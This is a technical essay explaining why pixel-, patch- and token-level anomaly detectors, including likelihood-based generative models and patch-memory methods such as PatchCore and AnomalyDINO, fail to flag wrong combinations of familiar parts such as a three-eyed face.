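# Why input-level anomaly detection misses semantic incoherence, and what a deeper model of normality needs

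## What semantic incoherence is and how anomaly detectors score an input

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that depart from the norm, usually with few or no abnormal examples to learn from. Banks use it to catch card fraud, factories to catch faulty parts, and hospitals to catch signs of disease. An anomaly detector learns from normal data and scores each new input by how far it deviates from the norm.

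In a photograph of a face with three eyes, almost any small square could have come from a photograph of a normal face. The skin has ordinary pores and colour, the light falls from one side across the whole face, and each eye has a lid, lashes and a highlight on the iris. The face is abnormal only because it has three eyes instead of two. Many detectors compute their score from single pixels, from small squares of the image (patches) or, in text, from tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. These input-level detectors don't model which parts belong together, so they may fail to flag the face.

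### From normal data to a score

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality, and they give that concept a probabilistic form. Normal data follow a distribution with density $p^+(x)$. The anomalies are the inputs where this density is low:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

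where $\tau$ is a threshold. Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs of faces, so a developer has to estimate it from examples. The estimate, or whatever stands in for it, is the model of normality. Developers train it on normal data because labelled anomalies hardly exist in most applications, and the few that do exist are a poor guide to what the next one will look like.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, described the simplest version of anomaly detection in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). A factory measures every widget it makes and rejects any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Its model of normality consists only of each measurement's average and standard deviation. Because the rule checks each measurement separately, a widget with an ordinary length and an ordinary width passes even if no good widget has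 ever had that combination.

For richer data, the score is usually a decreasing function of the density, such as $s(x) = -\log p(x)$, so that rare inputs score high. Any strictly increasing function could replace the logarithm, since only the ranking matters. Some detectors instead measure abnormality by the distance to the nearest normal examples, or by the error left when a model tries to reconstruct the input.

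Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, which is usually set by fixing $\alpha$, the share of normal inputs one is willing to flag by mistake. Ruff and colleagues define the accepted region as the smallest one that contains a normal input with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For a standard bell curve and $\alpha = 0.05$, that region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. A larger $\alpha$ catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. That can be worthwhile in medical diagnosis, where a missed anomaly is harmful, but it is a problem in monitoring, where there are many inputs. If one input in a thousand is anomalous and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector raises about fifty false alarms for each real anomaly, even if it misses none.

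Researchers who compare detectors mostly avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose four normal images score 10, 12, 15 and 21, and three anomalies score 14, 19 and 25. The anomaly at 14 scores above two of the normal images, the one at 19 above three, and the one at 25 above all four. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A value below 50% means that the detector tends to score anomalies as *more* normal than the normal data. The AUROC describes only the ranking, not how the detector performs at a particular threshold. With a threshold of 20, for example, this detector would flag one of the three anomalies and raise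 one false alarm.

### Local defects, new classes and wrong combinations

Ruff and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies from semantic ones. Their sensory example is a cut in the weave of a carpet, which deviates in low-level features such as edges and texture. Their semantic example is a dog among cats. Low-level features are unreliable for detecting the dog, because in their illustration a white cat's pixels are closer to the dog's than to the other cats'. A detector needs features characteristic of cats, such as whiskers and slit pupils.

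The three-eyed face fits neither description well. It has no cut or tear, and it is still plainly a face rather than a new class of object. It is closer to an older category, the group (or collective) anomaly, in which each member is normal but the set is not. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give the example of several large card payments in quick succession, each unremarkable alone, which together suggest a stolen card. In Ruff and colleagues' terms, each point can be normal under its own distribution while the series is anomalous under the joint distribution of all the points.

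Suppose half the people in a population have two brown eyes, the other half have two blue eyes, and nobody has one of each. Each eye is equally likely to be brown or blue, so its surprisal (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability) is 1 bit. A detector that adds up the surprisal of the separate eyes gives every face 2 bits, including a face with one brown and one blue eye. A detector that uses the joint distribution gives a matching pair 1 bit and a mixed pair infinite surprisal. Because the first detector gives every face the same score, its AUROC for detecting mixed pairs is exactly 50%, no better than chance.

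Semantic incoherence is a combination of familiar parts that violates what the whole should be, in number, position, relation or meaning. The literature uses "semantic anomaly" for both new classes and wrong combinations, but the subject here is only wrong combinations. Hojjati and colleagues define a semantic anomaly as a sample from a different class than the normal data. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, give the example of one species of iris among flowers of another, and *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) treats types of car, such as the minivan and the ambulance, as the anomaly in turn. *AnomalyDINO* (2024), which presents a patch-based detector, instead uses the term for a broken rule, such as a cable with two blue wires where there should be three different wires. *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated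 Images* (2025) uses it for unrealistic configurations of objects and violations of physical law or common sense. In industrial inspection, wrong combinations are called logical anomalies, which Batzner (2024), in *EfficientAD*, describes as invalid combinations of normal local features.

The double meaning matters when reading results, because a high AUROC on "semantic anomalies" often comes from a class-split test, in which the experimenter trains the detector on some classes of a dataset and treats the rest as anomalies. Bhattad, Rock and Forsyth (2018), in *Detecting Anomalous Faces with ‘No Peeking’ Autoencoders*, warn that the classes may differ so much that the test doesn't show how good the model of normality is. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, found a problem on three standard image collections when the held-out class overlaps the normal ones in the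 space where the detector compares them. Scores can then fall to chance or even invert, and whether a high or a low score indicates an anomaly can depend on which class was held out. Neither paper tested incoherent images in this way, but one would expect a three-eyed face to behave more like the overlapping classes, since nearly everything in it also occurs in normal faces.

### Kinds of incoherence

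Psychologists had sorted many of these cases decades before anyone built a deep anomaly detector. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations distinguish a real scene from a display of unrelated objects: support, interposition (an opaque object hides what is behind it), probability, position and size. They explained each relation through its violation, always with a fire hydrant, much as a linguist explains grammar through bad sentences. (Their example of a semantic violation in language is "the angry napkin", three ordinary words in an ordinary order.)

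The table takes its hydrant example from their list and adds a case with the wrong number of parts. Its last column lists what a detector would have to represent to register each case.

| Kind | Example | What the detector must represent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | A face with three eyes | How many of each part the whole has |
| Position | A hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street | Where things sit relative to each other |
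| Size | A hydrant larger than a building | Relative size, after allowing for distance |
| Relation | A building in the background passing through a solid hydrant | Which surface lies in front |
| Physical support | A hydrant floating in the air | What rests on what, and which things can fly |
| Meaning in context | A hydrant in a kitchen | Which objects belong in which setting |

These demands differ a good deal. A list of the objects present is enough to detect the hydrant in the kitchen, but not the hydrant on the mailbox, because, as Biederman and colleagues point out, hydrants and mailboxes both belong in a street. A list would also be enough to detect the third eye, provided that it included counts. Hafri and Firestone, in *The Perception of Relations*, point out that the world is more than a "bag of objects", and a detector that works from a bag of patches has even less information.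 The kinds of incoherence probably also differ in how much local evidence they leave. Where a building passes through a hydrant, two sets of contours overlap and may look odd by themselves, whereas the hydrant in the kitchen need not leave any such evidence.

People pick up most of this very fast. Biederman and colleagues showed viewers slides of scenes for 150 milliseconds each. In one experiment, viewers had to decide whether the object at a marked place was the one named beforehand. They were slower and less accurate when that object violated any relation except interposition. In a second experiment, they had to spot the violations themselves. They detected violations of probability, position and size, which depend on knowing what the object is, at least as accurately as floating objects and more accurately than interposition. Information about how an object fits its scene was therefore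 available within a single glance. This counts against the natural guess, at least in people, that vision first works out surfaces, then identifies objects, and checks how they fit together last.

However, their five relations do not cover the three-eyed face, because the extra eye is a flaw in the face itself, not in how the scene is arranged. Biederman and colleagues say that the relations concern the arrangement of well-formed objects, not the objects' features. For this reason, they rejected the most common proposal for a sixth relation, an object turned upside down.

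Later work on abnormal images fills part of this gap. *Object-Centric Anomaly Detection by Attribute-Based Reasoning* (Saleh, Farhadi and Elgammal) lists as abnormalities a missing typical attribute (a car without wheels), an atypical one (a car with wings), an attribute present to an unusual degree, and an object out of context. *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images* (Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues, 2015) derives three broad categories from experiments with human subjects: object-centric (such as the three-eyed face), scene-centric and contextual.

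The car with wings also suggests how to write incoherence down. Wings are not rare in photographs, only on cars, so the quantity that matters is the surprisal of an attribute *given* the category of the whole. Saleh, Farhadi and Elgammal computed it as

$$I(A_i = a \mid C_j, N) = -\log P(A_i = a \mid C_j, N)$$

where $A_i$ is an attribute, $a$ the response of a classifier for that attribute, $C_j$ the category and $N$ the condition that the object is normal. They gave more weight to attributes that vary little within a category and to attributes that their classifiers recognise reliably. On 1,228 images, half of them abnormal, this model reached an AUROC of 0.91 after training on normal images only. A one-class support vector machine, a standard detector that draws a boundary around the normal examples, reached 0.60 with attributes as its input too. So meaningful features did not suffice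 by themselves, and the way the model combined them made a large difference. The abnormal images came from web searches for words like "weird" and "strange", which probably favours blatant cases, and some of them were odd in texture or colour and not in their parts. There is also a hole in the scheme that matters for the running example. An attribute that records whether an object has eyes takes the same value for three eyes as for two.

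How wrong something is differs from how hard it is to notice, and *CAVE* (2025), a collection of photographs with commonsense anomalies, has annotators rate the two separately. An example for the surprise scale is a tree growing upside down from a roof, while the examples for difficulty include a misspelled word on a sign. A third eye would presumably rate as very surprising and very easy for a human to notice, so a detector's failure on it would be striking.

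### The claim to be tested

A three-eyed face has a density close to zero under the true distribution of photographs of faces, so a perfect estimate of that distribution would expose it as an anomaly. Whether the scores that real detectors compute from pixels, patches or tokens reflect this improbability is disputed.

An extra eye alters some pixels, so almost any score will move a little. Let $x$ be a normal face and $x'$ the same face with a third eye. The difference $s(x') - s(x)$ is useful only if it is large compared with the spread of scores among normal faces, which comes from differences in lighting, hair, background and other features. Suppose that scores for normal faces follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and that a third eye adds 2 points. The AUROC is then about 56%, and a threshold that flags 5% of normal faces flags about 7% of three-eyed ones. If the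 eye added 30 points, the AUROC would be about 98%. The claim is that input-level scores behave like the first case, where the third eye changes the score little compared with variation that has nothing to do with it.

The three-eyed face is an illustration. It seems to have no traceable origin in the research literature, and no published experiment appears to have tested detectors on a set of such faces. In the nearest direct test, Bhattad and colleagues collected 100 "weird" faces and mixed them with ordinary photographs of celebrities. They kept only pictures that an automatic face detector accepted as faces, about 3% of what they found, so the anomalies had to resemble normal faces at least roughly. But the set includes heavy makeup and masks along with doctored photographs and extreme expressions. Makeup and masks have unusual textures, which a detector could catch without modeling how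 the parts of a face fit together.

A careless test with three-eyed faces would have the same problem. If someone pastes the extra eye in crudely, the seam around it is a sensory anomaly, and a high score may reflect the seam. A fair test would pair each counterfactual image (one edited to contradict common knowledge) with a control edited by the same method whose content is still ordinary, such as a face with one of its two eyes replaced by another of the same kind. If a detector scores both versions alike, it has not detected the third eye, even if both scores are high.

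## Why the likelihood of the pixels barely registers a third eye

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Many such models also assign each image a likelihood (its probability or probability density under the model), which a detector can turn into an anomaly score. A generative model can represent the joint distribution of all the pixels rather than scoring each eye separately, so in principle it can assign a lower likelihood to a face because it has a third eye. However, the evidence of the third eye is a tiny part of a very large sum.

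### How a model computes the likelihood of an image

A digital colour image is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through this list in a fixed order and, at each step, gives a probability to every value that could come next. The likelihood of the image is the product of the probabilities of the values that actually occur. In terms of surprisal, the product becomes a sum:

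$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} -\log_2 p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

where $D$ is the number of values. A model that had learned nothing would give all 256 possibilities the same probability, so each value would cost 8 bits. A trained model needs far fewer, mainly because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

Suppose a face has a third eye on its cheek and a model predicts the image's pixels from top to bottom. The model assigns most of the probability to skin just before the upper lashes begin, so the first few dark pixels have high surprisal. A few rows later, the lashes and the edge of the lid make it clear that this is an eye, so the iris and lower lid are about as predictable as in any other eye. The extra surprisal from the third eye therefore comes mostly from those first few pixels.

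Flow models such as Glow take a different route. They pass the image through an invertible function $f$ that turns it into numbers with a simple known distribution, usually a bell curve:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a code and decode it again, only approximate the likelihood. Each model produces one number per image, and the detector flags images whose surprisal exceeds a threshold.

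### Thirty bits among thousands

Suppose, for illustration, that encoding a normal face takes an average of 3 bits per value. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so it takes about 36,900 bits. Some normal faces take more bits than others, since curly hair in front of a hedge is harder to predict than a bald head in front of a white wall. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits per value, or about 3,700 bits per image.

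Suppose also that one face photograph in a billion shows three eyes. (The share isn't exactly zero, because people edit photographs and paint eyes on their foreheads.) An ideal model would give a three-eyed face $x'$ the surprisal

$$-\log_2 p(x') = -\log_2 P(\text{three eyes}) - \log_2 p(x' \mid \text{three eyes})$$

The first term is $\log_2 10^9$, or about 30 bits. The second is the number of bits needed to encode all the other details of this face, again around 36,900, with much the same spread as for normal faces. So a third eye adds 30 bits to a score that already varies by thousands of bits. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 50.2%, and a threshold that flags 5% of normal faces flags about 5.1% of three-eyed ones.

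This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed spread. If the spread were ten times smaller, the AUROC would still be only 52%. For an AUROC of 98%, the spread would have to be about 10 bits for the whole image, or the third eye would have to add about 11,000 bits at the assumed spread.

An eye also has more detail than the skin it replaces. An eye of 12 × 6 pixels has 216 color values, and if each takes one more bit to encode than it would for skin, the score rises by 216 bits. That is about seven times the penalty for the wrong number of eyes, and an earring or a patterned collar could raise the score just as much.

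A difference of 30 bits is a probability ratio of about a billion to one, which would be decisive if the detector could compare the photograph with a copy without the third eye. But the detector has only the one photograph, so it compares the photograph's total log-likelihood with the totals for photographs of other people's faces.

A trained model may not even reach the ideal 30 bits. Training minimises the average surprisal of normal images. Suppose a model has learned everything about faces except how many eyes they have, and gives every face a 50% chance of a third one. This adds one unnecessary bit to the 36,900 for each normal face, and the extra eye adds only one bit to the surprisal of a three-eyed face. Learning the number of eyes would therefore improve the training objective by about 0.003%. A slightly better prediction of skin texture would probably improve it much more.

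### House numbers that score as more normal than photographs

The best-known evidence against likelihood as an anomaly score concerns a much cruder difference than an extra eye. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits of surprisal per value, and the house numbers only 2.389. With 3,072 values per image, the house numbers had about 3,300 fewer bits of surprisal. A detector that flags high surprisal would rate them as more normal than new photographs of the kind it was trained on.

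The same pattern appeared with PixelCNN and a VAE. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and a Glow trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models didn't help. Stopping the training early wouldn't have helped either, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. But a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest likelihood to images of one uniform colour, at 0.589 bits per value.

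To explain this, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated $\log p(x)$ by a quadratic function around the average image $x_0$. If the training data $p^*$ and the other dataset $q$ have the same average, the difference in mean log-likelihood is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

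where $\Sigma$ describes how much the pixel values of each dataset vary around $x_0$. Near a peak, $\log p$ curves downwards, so its second derivatives are negative. If $q$ also varies less than $p^*$, the two negatives multiply to a positive number and the unfamiliar dataset gets the higher likelihood. House numbers fit this description. Their average is similar to that of the photographs, and their variance, summed over the pixels, is lower in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2, and 53.6 against 68.1).

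This explanation predicts that pulling an image's pixel values towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood, and in tests on both datasets it did. The approximation is crude, and it has been worked out in full only for flows whose stretching term is the same for every image. But if it is roughly right, a three-eyed face in soft, even light will tend to get a higher likelihood than a two-eyed face in harsh sunlight.

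Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general explanation. The average log-likelihood that a model $P_\theta$ gives to data from any distribution $Q$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - \mathbb{H}[Q]$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model fits $Q$. The entropy $\mathbb{H}[Q]$ measures how unpredictable data from $Q$ are, regardless of the model. If the data are predictable enough, they get a high likelihood even though the model fits them badly. This can happen even when the model fits its training distribution perfectly.

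The same formula applies to the third eye. If the model is ideal and $Q$ is the distribution of three-eyed faces among all face photographs, the divergence is exactly $-\log_2 P(\text{three eyes})$, which is the 30 bits from before. Nearly all of the remaining 36,900 bits are entropy.

These experiments also allow a rough check on the assumed spread of 0.3 bits per value. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 9.5% for the likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using a later version of PixelCNN. If the gap between the two datasets was about as large as for Glow, and both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the standard deviation between images would be about 0.6 bits per value, twice the assumed figure. This estimate combines results from two different models on smaller images, so it only suggests that 0.3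 isn't too high.

### Repairs to the score

Several groups kept the generative model and changed how they computed the score. The simplest change is to flag surprisal that is too low as well as too high. The reason is that, in data with many dimensions, the input with the highest density can be one that practically never occurs. For a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions with standard deviation 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from it, because there is so much more volume at that distance. The region where nearly all samples fall is called the typical set.

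Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test for a batch of $M$ images. The batch passes if

$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \mathbb{H}[p] \right| \le \epsilon$$

They estimated the entropy $\mathbb{H}[p]$ by the average surprisal of the training images and set $\epsilon$ using batches of held-out normal images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. On CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs sorted into 100 classes, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average surprisal of CIFAR photographs was closer than that of new faces to the training average, so the test could not reliably reject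 the photographs without also rejecting faces.

If the total number of bits doesn't separate faces from trucks, it is unlikely to separate three eyes from two. Testing for typicality can even make detection harder, because a plain face in front of a plain wall takes fewer bits than average to encode, and adding an eye brings its total closer to the typical value. Averaging over a batch would help only in principle. With the illustrative numbers, a batch would need about 136,000 three-eyed faces before a difference of 30 bits amounted to three standard deviations of the average.

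The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues tries to subtract the variation that has nothing to do with an image's content. They noticed that the share of black background pixels in pictures of clothing had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. So they trained a second model, with the same architecture, on images in which they had replaced a random share of the pixels, typically 10 to 20%. The noise destroys much of the meaningful structure, so this background model mostly learns general statistics. The score is

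$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model, $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model, and a low value indicates an anomaly. The AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% for clothing against handwritten digits, and from 9.5% to 93.0% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They chose the settings with the help of other anomalous images, such as greyed CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tested the method on DNA from newly discovered classes of bacteria. New bacteria use the same four letters as the known ones, which makes this a little more like familiar parts in a new arrangement, and the gain was smaller there, from 62.6% to 75.5%.

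Ren and colleagues did not test incoherent images, and the ratio may well fail on them. By Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition, the entropy cancels out of the average ratio, which is an advantage. With an ideal face model, the average ratio for normal faces equals their divergence from the background model. For three-eyed faces, it equals their divergence from the background model minus 30 bits. The ratio therefore flags the third eye only if the extra eye increases the divergence from the background model by less than 30 bits, or about 0.14 bits for each of the eye's 216 values. But a face model should improve on the background model most at the eyes, so the increase could easily be larger. In that case, the three-eyed face would score as more normal than an ordinary one. A better background model would capture everything about faces except the number of eyes, and adding noise doesn't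 produce such a model.

Hierarchical VAEs offer a way to separate detail from content within one model. They describe an image by several layers of latent variables, $z_1$ to $z_L$. The lowest layers record fine detail and the highest record the overall content. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, point out that the lower layers usually have many more variables, so they dominate the likelihood, while the layers that matter most for meaning hardly affect it. Their score compares two lower bounds on the log-likelihood:

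$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$$

The first bound, $\mathcal{L}$, uses the image to set all the layers. $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ uses it to set only the layers above $k$, and the model fills in the $k$ lowest with its own predictions. The score is high when the image contains details that the higher layers don't predict.

This raised the AUROC from 26.8% to 98.4% on clothing against digits. The best version reached 89.1% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Havtorn and colleagues report the $k$ with the highest AUROC for each dataset, and finding it requires examples of the anomalies.

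Havtorn and colleagues also show how faces change as more layers come from the model's own predictions. Sunglasses turn into ordinary glasses and then disappear, and a man with long hair turns into a woman with long hair. A third eye would presumably disappear too. If so, their score has an advantage over the likelihood, because the mismatch between the eye and the skin predicted in its place extends over all of the eye's pixels and could amount to hundreds of bits instead of 30. But the sunglasses and the long hair cover more pixels than an eye. Whether a third eye would stand out against such rare but normal features is an open question, because the experiments with this score, like those with Ren and colleagues' score and the typicality test, only compared one dataset with another.

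Tests that separate one dataset from another may show little about whether a method detects meaning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 95% using a method that can't represent objects. They predicted each pixel value as a weighted sum of earlier ones and checked whether the errors were correlated. If a model accounts for an image well, its errors should look like white noise, so leftover correlation suggests an anomaly. Because a linear rule was enough, the datasets must differ in simple statistics.

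They therefore designed a harder test, in which the anomalies were CIFAR-100 photographs from classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10. Both datasets come from the same larger pool of images, so their low-level statistics should be more alike. The table gives the AUROC of four scores on the old and new tests. The compressor ratio works like Ren and colleagues' ratio but uses a general image compressor, such as PNG, as the reference.

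| Score | PixelCNN++, house numbers | PixelCNN++, new classes | VAE, house numbers | VAE, new classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 16% | 49% | 9% | 51% |
| Distance from the typical likelihood | 69% | 57% | 81% | 55% |
| Compressor ratio | 86% | 61% | 90% | 64% |
| White-noise test | 83% | 58% | 67% | 84% |

Most of the repairs lose much of their advantage on the new classes. The exception is the white-noise test on a VAE's errors, but it didn't consistently beat the other scores in a further experiment with generated images, where the difference in meaning was smaller. An extra eye is a smaller change than any of these new classes, so results on house numbers are weak evidence of how well these methods would detect one.

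### Whether the model, the test or density itself is at fault

Researchers disagree about what the likelihood paradox shows. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected the models were at fault because they seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than meaning, but left open that high-dimensional likelihood itself might be the problem. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report a more precise argument for the first view, made by Zhang and colleagues. If normal and anomalous images never overlap, a perfect model gives the anomalies a likelihood of zero and therefore an infinite surprisal. Real models don't do this, so they must fit the data imperfectly.

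Wang and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the test. A multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels shows the same paradox, with an AUROC of 2% for the likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the paradox is not specific to deep networks. Other scores computed from the same models do detect SVHN's house numbers, so the models must contain the relevant information. This argument is good for house numbers but weaker for incoherence, because the differences between those datasets were simple enough for a linear rule to find.

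Whether likelihood can reveal a third eye depends largely on whether its probability is zero or merely small. In a dataset of passport photographs, it might really be zero. An ideal model would then catch every three-eyed face, and we could fairly blame a real model for missing them. But data alone can't establish a probability of zero. A million faces without a third eye only support an estimate of about one in a million, or 20 bits. Any lower estimate has to come from the model's built-in assumptions, which can be wrong far from the training data. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by training two models on images generated by a VAE, for which they could approximate the true likelihood. They then made outliers that had a clearly higher likelihood under the VAE than normal images did. One of the two models, an energy-based model, gave the two groups largely overlapping likelihoods.

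A third position is that density is the wrong quantity even when the model is perfect. Le Lan and Dinh, whose argument Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise, observe that detection based on likelihood depends on how one represents the data. If $y = T(x)$ is an invertible re-encoding of the data, the density becomes

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x) \left| \frac{\partial T}{\partial x} \right|^{-1}$$

For example, suppose the brightness $x$ of a one-pixel image lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. A bright pixel at 0.8 then has four times the density of a dark one at 0.2. Storing $x^2$ instead makes the density the same everywhere, and storing $x^3$ gives the dark pixel four times the density of the bright one. Switching from $x$ to $x^3$ leaves the pixels unchanged and loses no information, but it reverses which one ranks as more anomalous.

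This is a strong objection to defining anomalies by low density, but it doesn't fully explain the paradox. Re-encoding changes densities but not the probabilities of discrete images, since renaming an outcome doesn't make it more or less likely. The PixelCNN of Nalisnick and colleagues, which modeled discrete pixel values, still assigned higher probability to house numbers than to photographs. The entropy explanation covers that case too.

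Likelihood ratios also avoid the objection, because the correction term is the same for both models and cancels. But the result then depends on the second model, and choosing that model means deciding which differences between images shouldn't count.

### More than one number per image

Recent work has moved away from summarising an image in one score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends a proof by Zhang and colleagues about the limits of any single score. If different images can share a score, then at least two distributions differ from the normal one and from each other but produce exactly the same scores as normal data, so no threshold on that score can tell the three apart. The proof doesn't show that these distributions include anything worth detecting. On the illustrative figures, though, three-eyed faces are very close to being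 an example, because the likelihood detects them with an AUROC of only 50.2%.

Jaziri and colleagues' own method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. It measures how images change during denoising, with several similarity measures at several noise levels, and keeps all the results as a list. One measure, for example, compares the structure of two images, and another compares the features a neural network extracts from them. They report that DISC matches or surpasses leading detectors and can tell different kinds of anomaly apart. The anomalies they consider include corrupted, flipped and partly blacked-out images and images from other datasets, but not images with surplus or misplaced parts.

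Still, using several noise levels could plausibly help with a third eye. Light noise leaves the eye visible, so the model restores it and little changes. Heavy noise wipes it out, and a model trained on normal faces will probably replace it with skin. If the original and restored images differ only under heavy noise, that would suggest that the eye itself looks normal but is in the wrong place. Sunglasses would probably produce the same pattern, as they did in the hierarchical VAE.

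## Why detectors built on learned features accept familiar parts in a wrong arrangement

Much of the variation in likelihood that hides a third eye comes from details such as hair and background. A detector can avoid some of it by comparing features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers that a neural network computes internally for an image or a part of it, and a network trained on many photographs has learned to disregard much of the detail. Detectors built this way do very well on standard tests. AnomalyDINO, for example, reaches an average AUROC of 99.5% on MVTec AD, a widely used collection of photographs of industrial products and materials. But a detector can flag a wrong arrangement only if its features record the arrangement and its score uses that information.

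### A memory of normal patches

PatchCore, a well-known detector for industrial inspection, needs no training of its own. It uses a network that has already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The network turns each patch of each normal image into a list of features, and the detector stores these lists in a memory bank:

$$\mathcal{M} = \bigcup_{i} \{p_1^{(i)}, \dots, p_n^{(i)}\}$$

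where $p_j^{(i)}$ holds the features of patch $j$ in normal image $i$. For a new image, the detector looks up the closest stored match for each patch, and in the simplest version the worst match determines the score:

$$d(p_j; \mathcal{M}) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} d(p_j, p), \qquad s(x) = \max_j \, d(p_j; \mathcal{M})$$

AnomalyDINO uses the same method with features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. Its patches measure 14 × 14 pixels, and its score is the average of the largest 1% of the distances, so that a single odd patch doesn't determine the score. An image of 448 × 448 pixels has 1,024 patches, so the score averages about ten distances.

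Suppose the features of a patch depend only on the pixels inside it. If we build a new image by copying, deleting or shuffling the patches of a normal image from the memory bank, every patch in the new image has an exact match in the bank. Every distance is then zero, and so is the score, which is the lowest possible. The formula has no term for where a patch occurs or how often, so a face cut into squares and reassembled at random would score zero, as would a face with twelve eyes.

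A new person's face won't match the bank exactly, but an extra eye still can't raise the largest distance. If someone copies one of the person's eyes onto the cheek, in line with the patch grid, every patch in the edited photograph also occurs in the original. The largest distance can even fall, if the copied eye covers a mole that had the worst match. The AUROC for telling edited faces from the originals is therefore at most 50%. AnomalyDINO's average can rise, because any eye patches among the ten worst matches would now count twice. But the score would then depend on how unusual the person's eyes look, not on how many there are.

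Adding more normal images to the bank can't raise the score of a three-eyed face, because the distance to the nearest match can only shrink or stay the same. More images help with scratches and dents because the scores of normal products fall while the defects still lack a close match. With 16 reference images instead of one, AnomalyDINO's average AUROC on MVTec AD rises from 96.6% to 98.4%.

The same mechanism explains a trade-off that *AnomalyDINO* reports. The detector accepts whatever is in the bank anywhere in the image. Screws in the test images lie at all angles, and adding rotated copies of a single reference image to the bank raised the AUROC for screws from 65.6% to 89.2%. But with rotated copies in the bank, the detector missed a transistor mounted at the wrong angle, which it had caught without them.

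A detector could also record where each normal patch came from. The simplest version computes the mean and standard deviation of every pixel across the normal images. It can detect that a transistor is missing from its usual place, but the objects must line up almost exactly from one photograph to the next. This is often possible in a factory, but faces in ordinary photographs vary in size, angle and position.

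### Two blue wires

In real networks, the features of a patch also depend on the rest of the image. DINOv2, for example, is a transformer, a type of network in which each layer updates the features of every patch using information from all the others. An eye on a cheek may therefore have different features from an eye in its usual place, and its anomaly score may be above zero. The detector can reliably flag the misplaced eye only if this difference is large compared with the differences among normal images.

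MVTec AD includes a suitable test, the swapped cable with two blue wires. AnomalyDINO had an AUROC of 92.7% on the cable category as a whole, with one reference image, but only 50.2% (±4.9 points) on the swapped cables, which is chance level. *AnomalyDINO* explains that each patch of the second blue wire closely matches a patch of the normal blue wire.

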